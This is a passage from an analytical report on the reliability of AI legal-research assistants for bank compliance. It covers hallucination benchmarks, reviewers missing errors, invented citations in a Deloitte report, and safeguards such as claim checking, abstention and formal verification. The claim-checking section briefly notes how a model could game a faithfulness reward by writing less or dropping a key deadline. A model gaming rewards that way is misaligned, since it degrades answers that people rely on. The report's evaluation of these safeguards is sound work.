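| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer of the questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more reliable. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often gave an incomplete answer. Almost half of its other answers contained a hallucination. It searched only articles written by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its refusals.

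Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. One Westlaw answer included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is impossible on a question of federal law. The tool also repeated statements from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and suppressed those to overruled cases. If so, a feature meant to protect users removed the citations they most needed to check.

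The marking was fairly reliable. A fourth person re-marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

The error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The questions also focused on court decisions, where a tool can mistake a party's argument for the court's ruling. That error matters less when the source is a rulebook.

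In one respect, the figures overstate how reliable the assistants are for compliance work. Magesh and colleagues counted a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true and relevant, so an answer that gave the bank only the GDPR deadline and cited Article 33 would count as accurate.

### Assistants compared with lawyers

A later test did include a human comparison. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published its *VLAIR* report on legal research in October 2025. It tested three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, contributed by law firms. Lawyers from one firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tools except generative AI.

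Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT 80%. These are average marks with partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were fully correct.

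The specialist tools' main advantage over ChatGPT was their sources, which scored six points higher on average. As in the AI Act challenge, a general-purpose model was about as accurate as specialist tools.

The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, so their lower overall score doesn't mean that they were more often completely wrong. Vals believes that they lost marks mostly because their answers were short and left out parts of the reference answer. Although a client might prefer a short answer, a compliance officer needs the missing parts.

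Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these and ChatGPT did as well on them as on the others. On a question about all 50 states, Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi relied on an incomplete summary. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave complete answers but cited few good sources. The bank faces a similar difficulty whenever its duties come from several regulators.

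The test made searching easier than usual because the questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search. It also allowed no follow-up questions. Vals collected the answers in July 2025, so newer versions of the systems may do better. Vals discloses that at least one of the companies tested is a customer.

The scores from the three tests aren't comparable, because each test marks the same mistake differently. The table applies each test's rules to the bank's question.

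| Flaw in the answer | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI | Virgolin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the report to the financial supervisor | No penalty | Can lose marks for accuracy | Fails if a criterion mentions the report |
| Adds a false duty to notify the ECB | Hallucinated | Loses marks for accuracy | Usually loses marks only for length |
| Cites an article that doesn't support the claim | Hallucinated | Loses marks for sources | Loses marks for references |
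| Cites nothing | Incomplete | Loses marks for sources | Loses marks for references |

The difference between Lexis+ AI's 65% accurate in 2024 and Pharos's 90% fully correct in 2026 therefore doesn't measure progress. Lexis+ AI might have scored lower under the 2026 criteria, which penalise omissions, and Pharos might have scored lower under the 2024 definition, which penalises every false claim.

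Vals also lets companies withdraw before it publishes their results, which probably makes the published products look better than the market as a whole. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Lexis+ AI withdrew from the first Vals study, which covered seven other legal tasks. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal research company vLex withdrew from the later study and said the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. A firm that uses Lexis+ AI or Westlaw therefore won't find its product in the Vals research results and would have to rely on tests that didn't need the seller's consent, such as the comparison on unemployment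 insurance law by Afane and colleagues, in which neither product did well.

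## Do the people who check the answers catch the errors?

A firm can have an officer check each answer before anyone acts on it. Comparing an answer with Article 33 of the GDPR takes a few minutes, and an experienced officer may notice at once that a deadline looks wrong. The officer also has good reason to be careful, because mistakes can lead to penalties. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes this argument about lawyers, who check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who file invented cases.

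People miss many errors. In two experiments that counted the errors people missed, they missed more than half of the wrong answers or ratings an AI gave them. Neither experiment involved compliance officers, and most of the other evidence also comes from students, the general public or other professions.

### What a thorough check takes

Reading the cited provision reveals only some of the errors an answer can contain.

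| Error in the answer | What the officer must do to find it |
|---|---|
| An invented provision | Look up its number |
| A wrong deadline | Read the cited paragraph |
| A missing exception | Read the rest of the article, and any definitions and provisions it refers to |
| An outdated rule | Check when the provision took effect and whether a later act changed it |
| A missing duty | Search every other law that might apply |

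The first two checks take minutes, but the last can take as long as answering the question from scratch, because the officer doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

An officer who is short of time may check a few claims and accept the rest. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models how much evidence such a spot check provides. For a fixed number of checks, a pass is weaker evidence when the answer is longer, and it is especially weak when errors are rare.

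Suppose half of an assistant's answers contain no false claims, the other half contain exactly one, and the officer checks five randomly chosen claims in each answer. If each answer makes ten claims, the officer misses the false claim in half of the faulty answers. The probability that an answer that passes has no false claims is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 67%. If each answer makes 20 claims, the probability is 57%, hardly better than the 50% before the check. But if each faulty 20-claim answer had four false claims, the probability would be 78%.

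Spot checks are therefore better at exposing a poor assistant than at finding the occasional error of a good one.

### Citations raise trust even when they are wrong

Citations make an answer easier to check, but they also make people trust it more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers used irrelevant links taken from other people's questions.

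Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so participants must have read the sources for even fewer answers.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 people, representative of US adults, read AI-generated search results on topics such as gun control and vaccines. References raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants who trusted the AI more spent less time evaluating its results.

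These participants had little to lose if an answer was wrong, so a compliance officer would probably check more often. Experience with errors may also make people more careful. In a survey of 380 law students in India, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But an officer whose assistant is right nine times out of ten will rarely see such errors, and may check less over time.

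Sources help people who use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which researchers watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT. When its first answer was wrong, participants accepted it in nine of 13 cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 average when they accepted a correct answer. Participants overcame a wrong answer 11 times over the whole study, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

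The researchers then ran a larger experiment with trivia questions and an imaginary assistant that was wrong half the time. Participants followed its wrong answers less often when it gave clickable sources, and more often when it gave an explanation. Compliance assistants usually give both, so the two effects may offset each other.

Links probably help less with checking compliance answers than trivia answers, because a compliance answer may depend on several laws, while a single web page can usually settle a trivia question.

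### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Psychologists call relying too much on automated advice *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, known from research in settings such as aviation. People follow incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. An officer who relies on an incomplete answer makes the second mistake. According to the report, the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

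One of the clearest measurements comes from outside law, in *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted wrong ratings among the system's correct ones and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. In an answer about regulations, a wrong paragraph number or a missing condition is closer to the smaller kind of error.

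When the experts disagreed with the AI, they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

The evidence on judges is more encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who use risk-estimation software and finds that it has at most a very modest effect on their decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. But judges can weigh a risk estimate against the rest of the case, while compliance officers often ask the assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they have less to check its response against.

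Specialists may also miss mistakes in areas of law they don't know well. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers about complex or unfamiliar law well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. A bank's data protection specialist might spot an error about Article 33 immediately, but know too little about DORA to notice that an answer leaves it out.

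Reviewers may also be less critical of an answer they like. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, where judges decided a case first and then asked a language model to justify the decision. The study warns that judges can easily overlook errors that support their decision. Similarly, an officer who hopes that an incident isn't "major" may not look hard at an answer that supports that conclusion.

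### Trials with law students

The experiments closest to compliance research tested whether AI improves law students' work. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools, the legal RAG product Vincent and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which had no legal database. Each of 127 students completed two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The tasks included writing a client email and analysing a complaint.

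According to LawNext (2025), both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The work improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. This makes review harder, because the work looks more reliable without consistently being more accurate.

The students' finished work contained three hallucinations when they used Vincent and 11 when they used o1-preview. If every student finished, there were 254 assignments with each tool, so few assignments contained a hallucination. But the students had a chance to check their work first, and LawNext doesn't report how many hallucinations they removed. The counts also don't include rules that the students left out.

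Both tools are now old, and a current one might produce fewer errors. That wouldn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to find.

In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students a series of tasks. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to summarise legal materials produced work that was 50% to 70% better. They also did better on a later task in which nobody had AI. This lends some support to human review, since a good AI summary may help the reviewer understand the law.

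In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse, so some students evidently accepted changes they should have rejected. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* notes that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed. Chance may have too, because work that scores unusually well once tends to score closer to the average next time. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate these causes.

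### Invented sources that passed professional review

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on how it enforces the conditions for receiving welfare payments. The report cited books and articles that don't exist. Emails and other documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show how several checks missed the errors.

On 1 July, three days before Deloitte was due to deliver the final report, the department sent the firm a list of "initial formatting issues" in the references. Nine entries were about broken links and three were about page numbers. The report cited one invented book in six footnotes, but none of them had a link, so testing the links couldn't have exposed it.

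An academic noticed the errors after publication, and a journalist asked about four of the works on 22 August. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Its list of corrections covered just those four works. On 27 August the journalist pointed out that the report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Deloitte's second review had missed this serious error, apparently because it dealt only with problems others had already found.

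The department then checked the references one by one. It found more works it couldn't locate, and a citation to nonexistent sections, 42UC to 42UO, of the Social Security (Administration) Act. But its notes mostly cover whether each source exists and has the right title, authors and date, and seldom whether it supports the report's claim. The department also marked two citations as accurate although they placed the same article in different journals.

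Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee, Newsday (2025) reports. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned, according to BusinessNow. The documents don't establish which errors came from that tool.

Courts have found similar errors in lawyers' filings. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite news reports of a 2023 case in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and of a 2025 case involving the 42nd-largest US law firm by headcount. Courts sanctioned the lawyers in both. Nobody had done the simple check of looking up every cited decision in a reliable database before filing. The second case came more than a year after the first made headlines, so the threat of sanctions doesn't make every lawyer check.

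Invented sources are among the easiest errors to find, because a search for the source turns up nothing. An answer that cites a real provision but omits an exception is harder to spot and less likely to make the news, so published incidents are probably a poor guide to which errors reviewers miss most often. Opposing lawyers and judges may also look up the citations in a court filing. An answer that a bank uses internally has no such readers, so an error may surface only when a supervisor investigates.

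### Would people do better without the assistant?

People also make mistakes when they work alone, so reviewers missing errors doesn't prove that a firm should avoid AI. In the trial with Vincent, students without AI produced about as many hallucinations as those who used it, according to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The government attorneys who surveyed unemployment insurance law and the lawyers in the Vals AI test also left things out.

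Experts can prefer AI answers to those of their colleagues. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a Reuters report on a Stanford study in which law professors answered 40 questions about contract law. When they compared the answers without knowing who had written them, they chose the AI's 75% of the time. They judged which answer would help students most, so the result doesn't show how many errors the AI's or the professors' answers contained.

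None of these studies measured how often compliance officers make mistakes when they research a question by hand. Without that figure, a firm can't tell whether officers who use an AI assistant miss fewer duties than those who don't. To find out, it would have to give both groups the same questions.

The order in which the officer works may matter a lot. Suppose an assistant omits 5% of the applicable duties and an officer working alone omits 10%. An officer who accepted every answer unchecked would miss fewer duties than one who worked alone. Now suppose the officer read each answer and caught 44% of the omissions, as the experts did with teaching videos. The officer would still miss 2.8% of duties. That estimate is probably optimistic, because those experts could see a rating to disagree with.

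If the officer instead listed the duties before reading the answer and then combined the two lists, only 0.5% would be missing, provided the officer and the assistant missed duties independently. In practice they would tend to miss some of the same duties, so the figure would be higher. Writing the list first also protects the officer from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite an experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentencing decisions at least as much as a precedent did.

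But an officer who first researches every question independently will save little or no time. Vincent shortened five of the six tasks by 14% to 37%, or 8 to 22 minutes on a task that would otherwise take an hour, and those times included only the checking that students chose to do. Independent research may be a poor use of an hour for a routine question. In the case of the stolen customer data, an omission could mean missing a four-hour deadline, so the bank would do better to prepare its list of duties before a theft happens.

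## Which technical safeguards reduce errors, and at what cost?

Because reviewers miss so many errors, developers also try to remove errors before anyone reads the answer. Some make the model list its claims under the rule that supports each one, or have it revise an answer until the answer scores higher. Four other safeguards have published results: training the generator to cope with irrelevant passages, checking each claim, declining to answer, and testing the answer with formal logic.

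In the bank's case, the search might not return DORA (a missing rule). The answer might include a weekend extension that banks don't have (a misstated rule). Or the answer might leave out the duty to inform clients, even though the passage on it is in the prompt (an omitted duty).

| Safeguard | Missing rule | Misstated rule | Omitted duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed passages | No | Partly | Partly |
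| Claim checking | No | Mostly | No |
| Abstention | Only if something reveals the gap | Partly | No |
| Formal checking | Partly | Yes, if logic can express the rule | Only if the answer claims to be complete |

### Training on relevant and irrelevant passages

A search usually returns some irrelevant passages, and a small model may build them into its answer. Retrieval-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) trains the generator on prompts that contain such passages. Deußer and colleagues did it in three steps:

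1. They used their own retriever to build the training prompts. In 70% of them, the right passage appeared with three irrelevant ones. The other 30% had four irrelevant passages and no right one.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote a model answer for each prompt. It had to give its reasons first, use only the supplied passages, and state when they didn't settle the question.
3. They trained the small models to reproduce these answers, using a method called LoRA that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

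The training needs only 150 to 200 examples and one GPU. The table shows RePASs before and after training. The Australian columns show how the models trained on the Abu Dhabi rules performed on questions about Australian case law.

| Model | RePASs, Abu Dhabi rules | Obligation coverage, Abu Dhabi rules | RePASs, Australian case law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 → 0.725 | 0.301 → 0.409 | 0.642 → 0.581 |
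| Teuken-7B | 0.673 → 0.713 | 0.332 → 0.397 | 0.559 → 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 → 0.666 | 0.167 → 0.277 | 0.477 → 0.453 |

Two other models were tried without success. DeepSeek's output became inconsistent after the new weights were merged in, and Gemma-3 learned almost nothing from the examples.

The score gains of 0.040 to 0.072 don't show that the answers are better grounded in the rules, because models scored almost as well in the closed-book control. The rise in coverage is better evidence, but even after training, the best of the three models covered only 41% of the obligations it was given.

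Including three sample answers in the prompt helped Qwen as much as training did but lowered the scores of Teuken and Gemma-2, so a firm would have to test both methods on its own model.

The 30% of prompts without the right passage should teach a model to abstain, which would be valuable in compliance. RePASs can't show whether the model learned to do so, because it gives no credit for a justified abstention.

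The Australian results suggest that the models partly learned a style of answering. Deußer and colleagues explain that the trained models gave short answers suited to numbered rules, which covered very little of a long judgment. They advise firms to prepare separate training data for each body of rules. A bank moving from one rulebook to another may not need to, since two rulebooks resemble each other more than either resembles a judgment, but Deußer and colleagues didn't test this.

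### Checking each claim

A claim checker works on the finished answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe one for questions about company accounts:

1. A model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact, and sorts them by type, such as a figure, a date or a calculation.
2. A second model matches each claim with the retrieved text that bears on it.
3. The checker marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a calculation, such as a profit margin, software redoes the arithmetic.
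4. The system searches again for evidence on each failed claim and rewrites the claim with a citation. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer.

On FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims were contradicted or unverifiable. FinGround, which removes claims that lack support, reduced this to 3.6% with the same retrieved text. But its answers were no more accurate (75.1% were right, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o). A supported claim can still be the wrong answer to the question, for instance because it gives last year's figure.

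Rewriting also introduced new errors in 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. FinGround can delete failed claims instead, but this lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, depending on the test set. Deletion could do even more harm at a bank. For example, an answer might say that the bank has 24 hours from classification to notify its financial supervisor, when the limit is four hours. Deleting that claim would also remove the only mention of the supervisor. A visible warning next to the claim would be more useful.

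The financial cost is small. With an 8-billion-parameter checker trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, FinGround costs about $0.003 per question and takes at most 3.8 seconds for 95% of questions. Using GPT-4o itself as the checker raises these figures to $0.047 and 8.2 seconds.

Yin and colleagues, who work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, use claim checks during training, so users don't have to wait for them. A model with 32 billion parameters counts the false claims in each practice answer, and the generator earns a reward of

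e^(−*η* × min(errors, *γ*))

Here *η* sets how fast the reward shrinks with each error, and *γ* caps the number of errors that count. An answer with no errors gets a reward of 1. A model could get that by writing almost nothing, so a second reward is 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The final reward is the average of the two.

This raised faithfulness by 1.6 to 3.6 points out of 100. Without the second reward, one model's answers fell from an average of 13.5 facts to 12.0. But the second reward only counts facts, so a model could replace the four-hour deadline with something trivial without lowering its reward. The model also isn't penalised for leaving out a duty that the untrained model also omitted.

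### Do results on company accounts carry over to rules?

Checking each claim in an answer works only partly for regulation. Yin and colleagues define a claim by four elements: a company, a measure, a value and a date. A regulatory duty also has conditions and an event that starts its deadline, and its exceptions may be in another article. Only 5.2% of the claims in FinGround's test of its checker concerned regulation, and the paper's example of an error in this group is an invented reference to a securities rule. Software can catch an invented reference by looking the rule up, but that lookup can't catch a missing exception. Hedged wording such as "approximately" caused 52% of the checker's false alarms, and accurate legal answers may trigger them too because they contain many qualifications such as "where feasible".

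*ComplianceNLP* provides some evidence from actual rules. Removing the claim checker lowered the share of grounded output from 94.2% to 86.7%. The same checking model both filtered the output and measured the result, which biases the result in its favor, although its scores correlated well with human ratings (0.83). Grounding was 97.1% when no cross-references were involved and 84.6% when there were three or more, as in the bank's question.

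Clinical guidelines also resemble regulations, since they tell doctors what to do and under which conditions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checked and corrected answers claim by claim, for about $50 in total. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts. After correction, 32 answers (1.7%) still had genuine errors. The paper recommends a separate check for thresholds, ranges and the strength of a recommendation, because the checker was weakest there. The equivalents in regulations would be deadlines and the difference between "must" and "may".

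Checkers do worse when a citation is real but the answer misdescribes the source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from court briefs, and the best system scored an F1 of 68.8%. Misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports high overall accuracy for checkers of this kind, but warns that the average hides the most harmful mistake, marking an unsupported claim as supported. An officer who sees that verdict has less reason to open the article.

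### Should the checker rewrite the answer or only flag it?

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) tested a checker on 185 legal questions. One model drafts the answer, and a second copy of the model judges each claim. The second copy sees the draft and the passages but not the reasoning behind the draft. Two people with legal training judged 148 of the claims independently. The checker had flagged 88% of the claims they considered under-supported, and 80% of its flags were right.

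One in five of the checker's flags was wrong, which is accurate enough to guide a reader but was not accurate enough to control the system. When the system had to redraft each answer until nearly every claim passed, the share of answers that were correct and properly cited fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The wrong flags made it keep rewriting sound claims, and the drafts got worse each time.

FinGround's more successful rewrites usually change only the failed claims, which may be why they do less damage. But neither paper shows that checking made answers more accurate, and Qian and colleagues say outright that none of their results shows such a gain from the checker. For about three times the cost of a single model, the user gets a list of the answer's claims with a verdict on each. This would help an officer decide which articles to open first, but the list leaves out any duty that the answer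 doesn't mention.

### Abstaining

An assistant can avoid some errors by declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong, but staff then have to research those questions themselves.

In an invented example, an assistant answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and estimates its confidence in each answer. The firm can have it decline the 20 or 40 questions on which it is least confident. When confidence is an informative but imperfect guide to accuracy, this typically prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some correct ones.

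| Questions declined | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 20 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 60 | 3 | 5% |

The first 20 refusals prevent nine wrong answers, and the next 20 prevent three. If staff research every declined question correctly, the first 20 refusals are worthwhile when a wrong answer costs more than about 2.2 times as much as researching a question (20/9). The next 20 are worthwhile only when a wrong answer costs more than about 6.7 times as much (20/3), which is probably the case for questions where a mistake could lead to a penalty.

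Retrieval tends to make models decline fewer questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. Some of the drop is desirable, because the passages often contain the answer. But text on the right subject apparently also encourages a model to guess. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a result in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with passages that didn't contain enough information.

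Before trusting an answer, Joren and colleagues had a language model judge whether the passages were sufficient, meaning that they supported some plausible answer to the question. The judge works without a reference answer, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

The leading models of the time correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions the judge marked "insufficient", so declining all of them would lose many correct answers. The researchers combined the judge's verdict with the model's confidence to estimate the risk of error, and had the system decline when the risk exceeded a chosen threshold. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%. For one weak model on a hard set of questions, adding the verdict was no better than using confidence alone.

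Simpler methods did worse. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and small models instructed to abstain did not reliably do so.

The definition of sufficiency is a poor fit for compliance. If the search returns only Article 33 of the GDPR, the passages support a plausible answer about whom the bank must notify, so a judge could easily call them sufficient. The judge would have to know that DORA exists to see that something is missing. The Digital Omnibus proposal also supports a plausible answer about the deadline, 96 hours. One less expensive version is even less suitable, because it splits the retrieved text into chunks and accepts the whole if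 any chunk suffices, whereas the bank's duties come from several laws. A firm could improve the check by giving the judge a list of the laws that normally apply to a data breach and having it confirm that the passages cover each one.

An assistant can also abstain on part of an answer. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims, marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered, and treats a wrong verdict as worse than none. It made five serious errors on 141 test claims, compared with 20 for the same model without the retrieved rules. An assistant with a similar "not covered" label could give the bank its GDPR deadlines and apply the label to the contract with the business partner, which is more helpful than declining the whole question.

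### Testing an answer with formal logic

A claim checker is a language model and can misjudge a claim like any other. Formal checking leaves the final judgement to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a product, Automated Reasoning checks, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*:

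1. A language model translates the firm's rules into logic. It defines variables, such as the type of report, and rules that connect them. Experts can then correct the translation.
2. When an answer arrives, three language models each translate it into facts and a conclusion. The system goes on only if the three translations are logically equivalent.
3. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the facts.

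Suppose the rules include the weekend extension and its exception for banks, and Monday is a working day.

| Claim in the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| A bank may file a final report due on Saturday by noon on Monday. | Valid: it follows from the rules |
| A bank may file an intermediate report due on Saturday by noon on Monday. | Invalid: it contradicts the rules |
| A bank may file a report due on Saturday by noon on Monday. | Undetermined: true of a final report, false of an intermediate one |

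The third result is especially useful because the solver produces one case in which the claim holds and another in which it fails, so the officer can see which condition the answer left out.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each, with no human corrections to the translated rules. They report 99.4% soundness, defined as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The system approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and ten of its 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong.

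An officer who sees an approval cares how often approvals are wrong, which depends on how many of the answers being checked are faulty. In the test, a third of the answers were faulty. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and the solver performed as it did in the test, about 1.3% of the solver's approvals would be wrong. A single language model given time to reason approved 55% of the valid test answers, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. The solver's approvals were therefore somewhat more reliable, but it sent far more valid answers back for review.

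Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds, but correcting the translated rules takes much longer. For one airline's refund policy, it took several hours. After the corrections, the system approved 45.5% of valid answers, up from 25%, and no wrong answers, down from two. However, the test had only 62 answers, and the team used some of them while making the corrections. A 274-page document produced 1,467 logical rules, so a bank would need far longer to check its translation of the GDPR, DORA and the delegated acts, and would have to repeat part of the work after each amendment. In June 2026, AWS announced tools that reduce this work, but noted that the results still depend on how well the customer has defined the policy (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

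### Why translation limits formal checking

The solver reasons exactly, but only from the translation it is given. If the translation drops the exception for banks, the solver will wrongly conclude that a bank can use the weekend extension, even though its proof is valid. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that in such cases a solver can make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

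To measure translation errors, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver compared the two logical versions, which matched for only 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the law. After a model diagnosed the faulty step and the system repaired it, 78% to 95% matched.

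The two logical versions can match even when the translation is wrong, because a condition dropped in the first step will be missing from the English version too. A separate entailment model flagged possible changes in meaning in about 16% of the matching rules, though that model is unreliable on legal text. The rules that repair didn't fix had exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depend on another fact, all of which are common in DORA. The researchers translated each rule on its own, without the definitions and cross-references it depends on. An and colleagues also had trouble with exceptions. The airline's policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation treated the two rules as contradictory.

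Other terms are open-textured, which means that applying them to a case takes judgement. The GDPR requires notification "without undue delay" unless a breach is "unlikely to result in a risk". A programmer can represent the second phrase as a true-or-false variable, but someone still has to decide which value is right for the stolen account details. The solver can then work out the consequences, but it can't determine whether an hour the bank spent confirming the theft was undue delay.

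Translating a rule several times can reveal some of its ambiguous terms. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model translate safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times and used differences between the versions to find ambiguous wording. A bank could do the same with its rules and send the ambiguous ones to a lawyer before anyone asks about them.

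Formal checking has one advantage over the other safeguards. It compares the answer with all the rules the firm has translated, whatever the search returned. If an answer says that the bank has to notify *only* the data protection authority, the solver can reject it even though the search missed DORA. But the solver will approve an answer that says the bank must notify the authority, because that statement is true. To find the missing duties, the firm would have to enter the facts of the theft and have the software derive every duty that follows from the translated rules. An and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only for rules that someone had translated correctly and for facts that someone had already judged, such as whether the incident is major.

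## What must a firm show before its staff rely on the answers?

Even with these safeguards, the bank remains responsible for a wrong answer. If the assistant's answer omits the report to the financial supervisor and the bank misses the four-hour deadline, the bank has broken the rule. Supervisors ask banks how they control their AI tools, but their recent guidance mostly avoids fixed requirements. A bank therefore has to decide how many errors it can accept, and then test whether the assistant stays within that limit.

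### Who pays for a wrong answer

Under Article 83 of the GDPR, a bank that fails to notify the data protection authority can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority can fine a firm only if it infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. But a firm can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know the rule if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. A bank that missed a well-known duty because its AI assistant left it out of an answer would probably count as negligent.

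DORA is more explicit about suppliers. Article 19 lets a bank pay another company to file its incident reports, but the bank stays fully responsible for them.

Individuals can be liable too. Article 5 of DORA gives the bank's management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. Article 50 requires member states to let supervisors penalise members of that body, and other people responsible for a breach, subject to national law. In the UK, regulators can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Records of a serious test would help a manager show that they took such steps.

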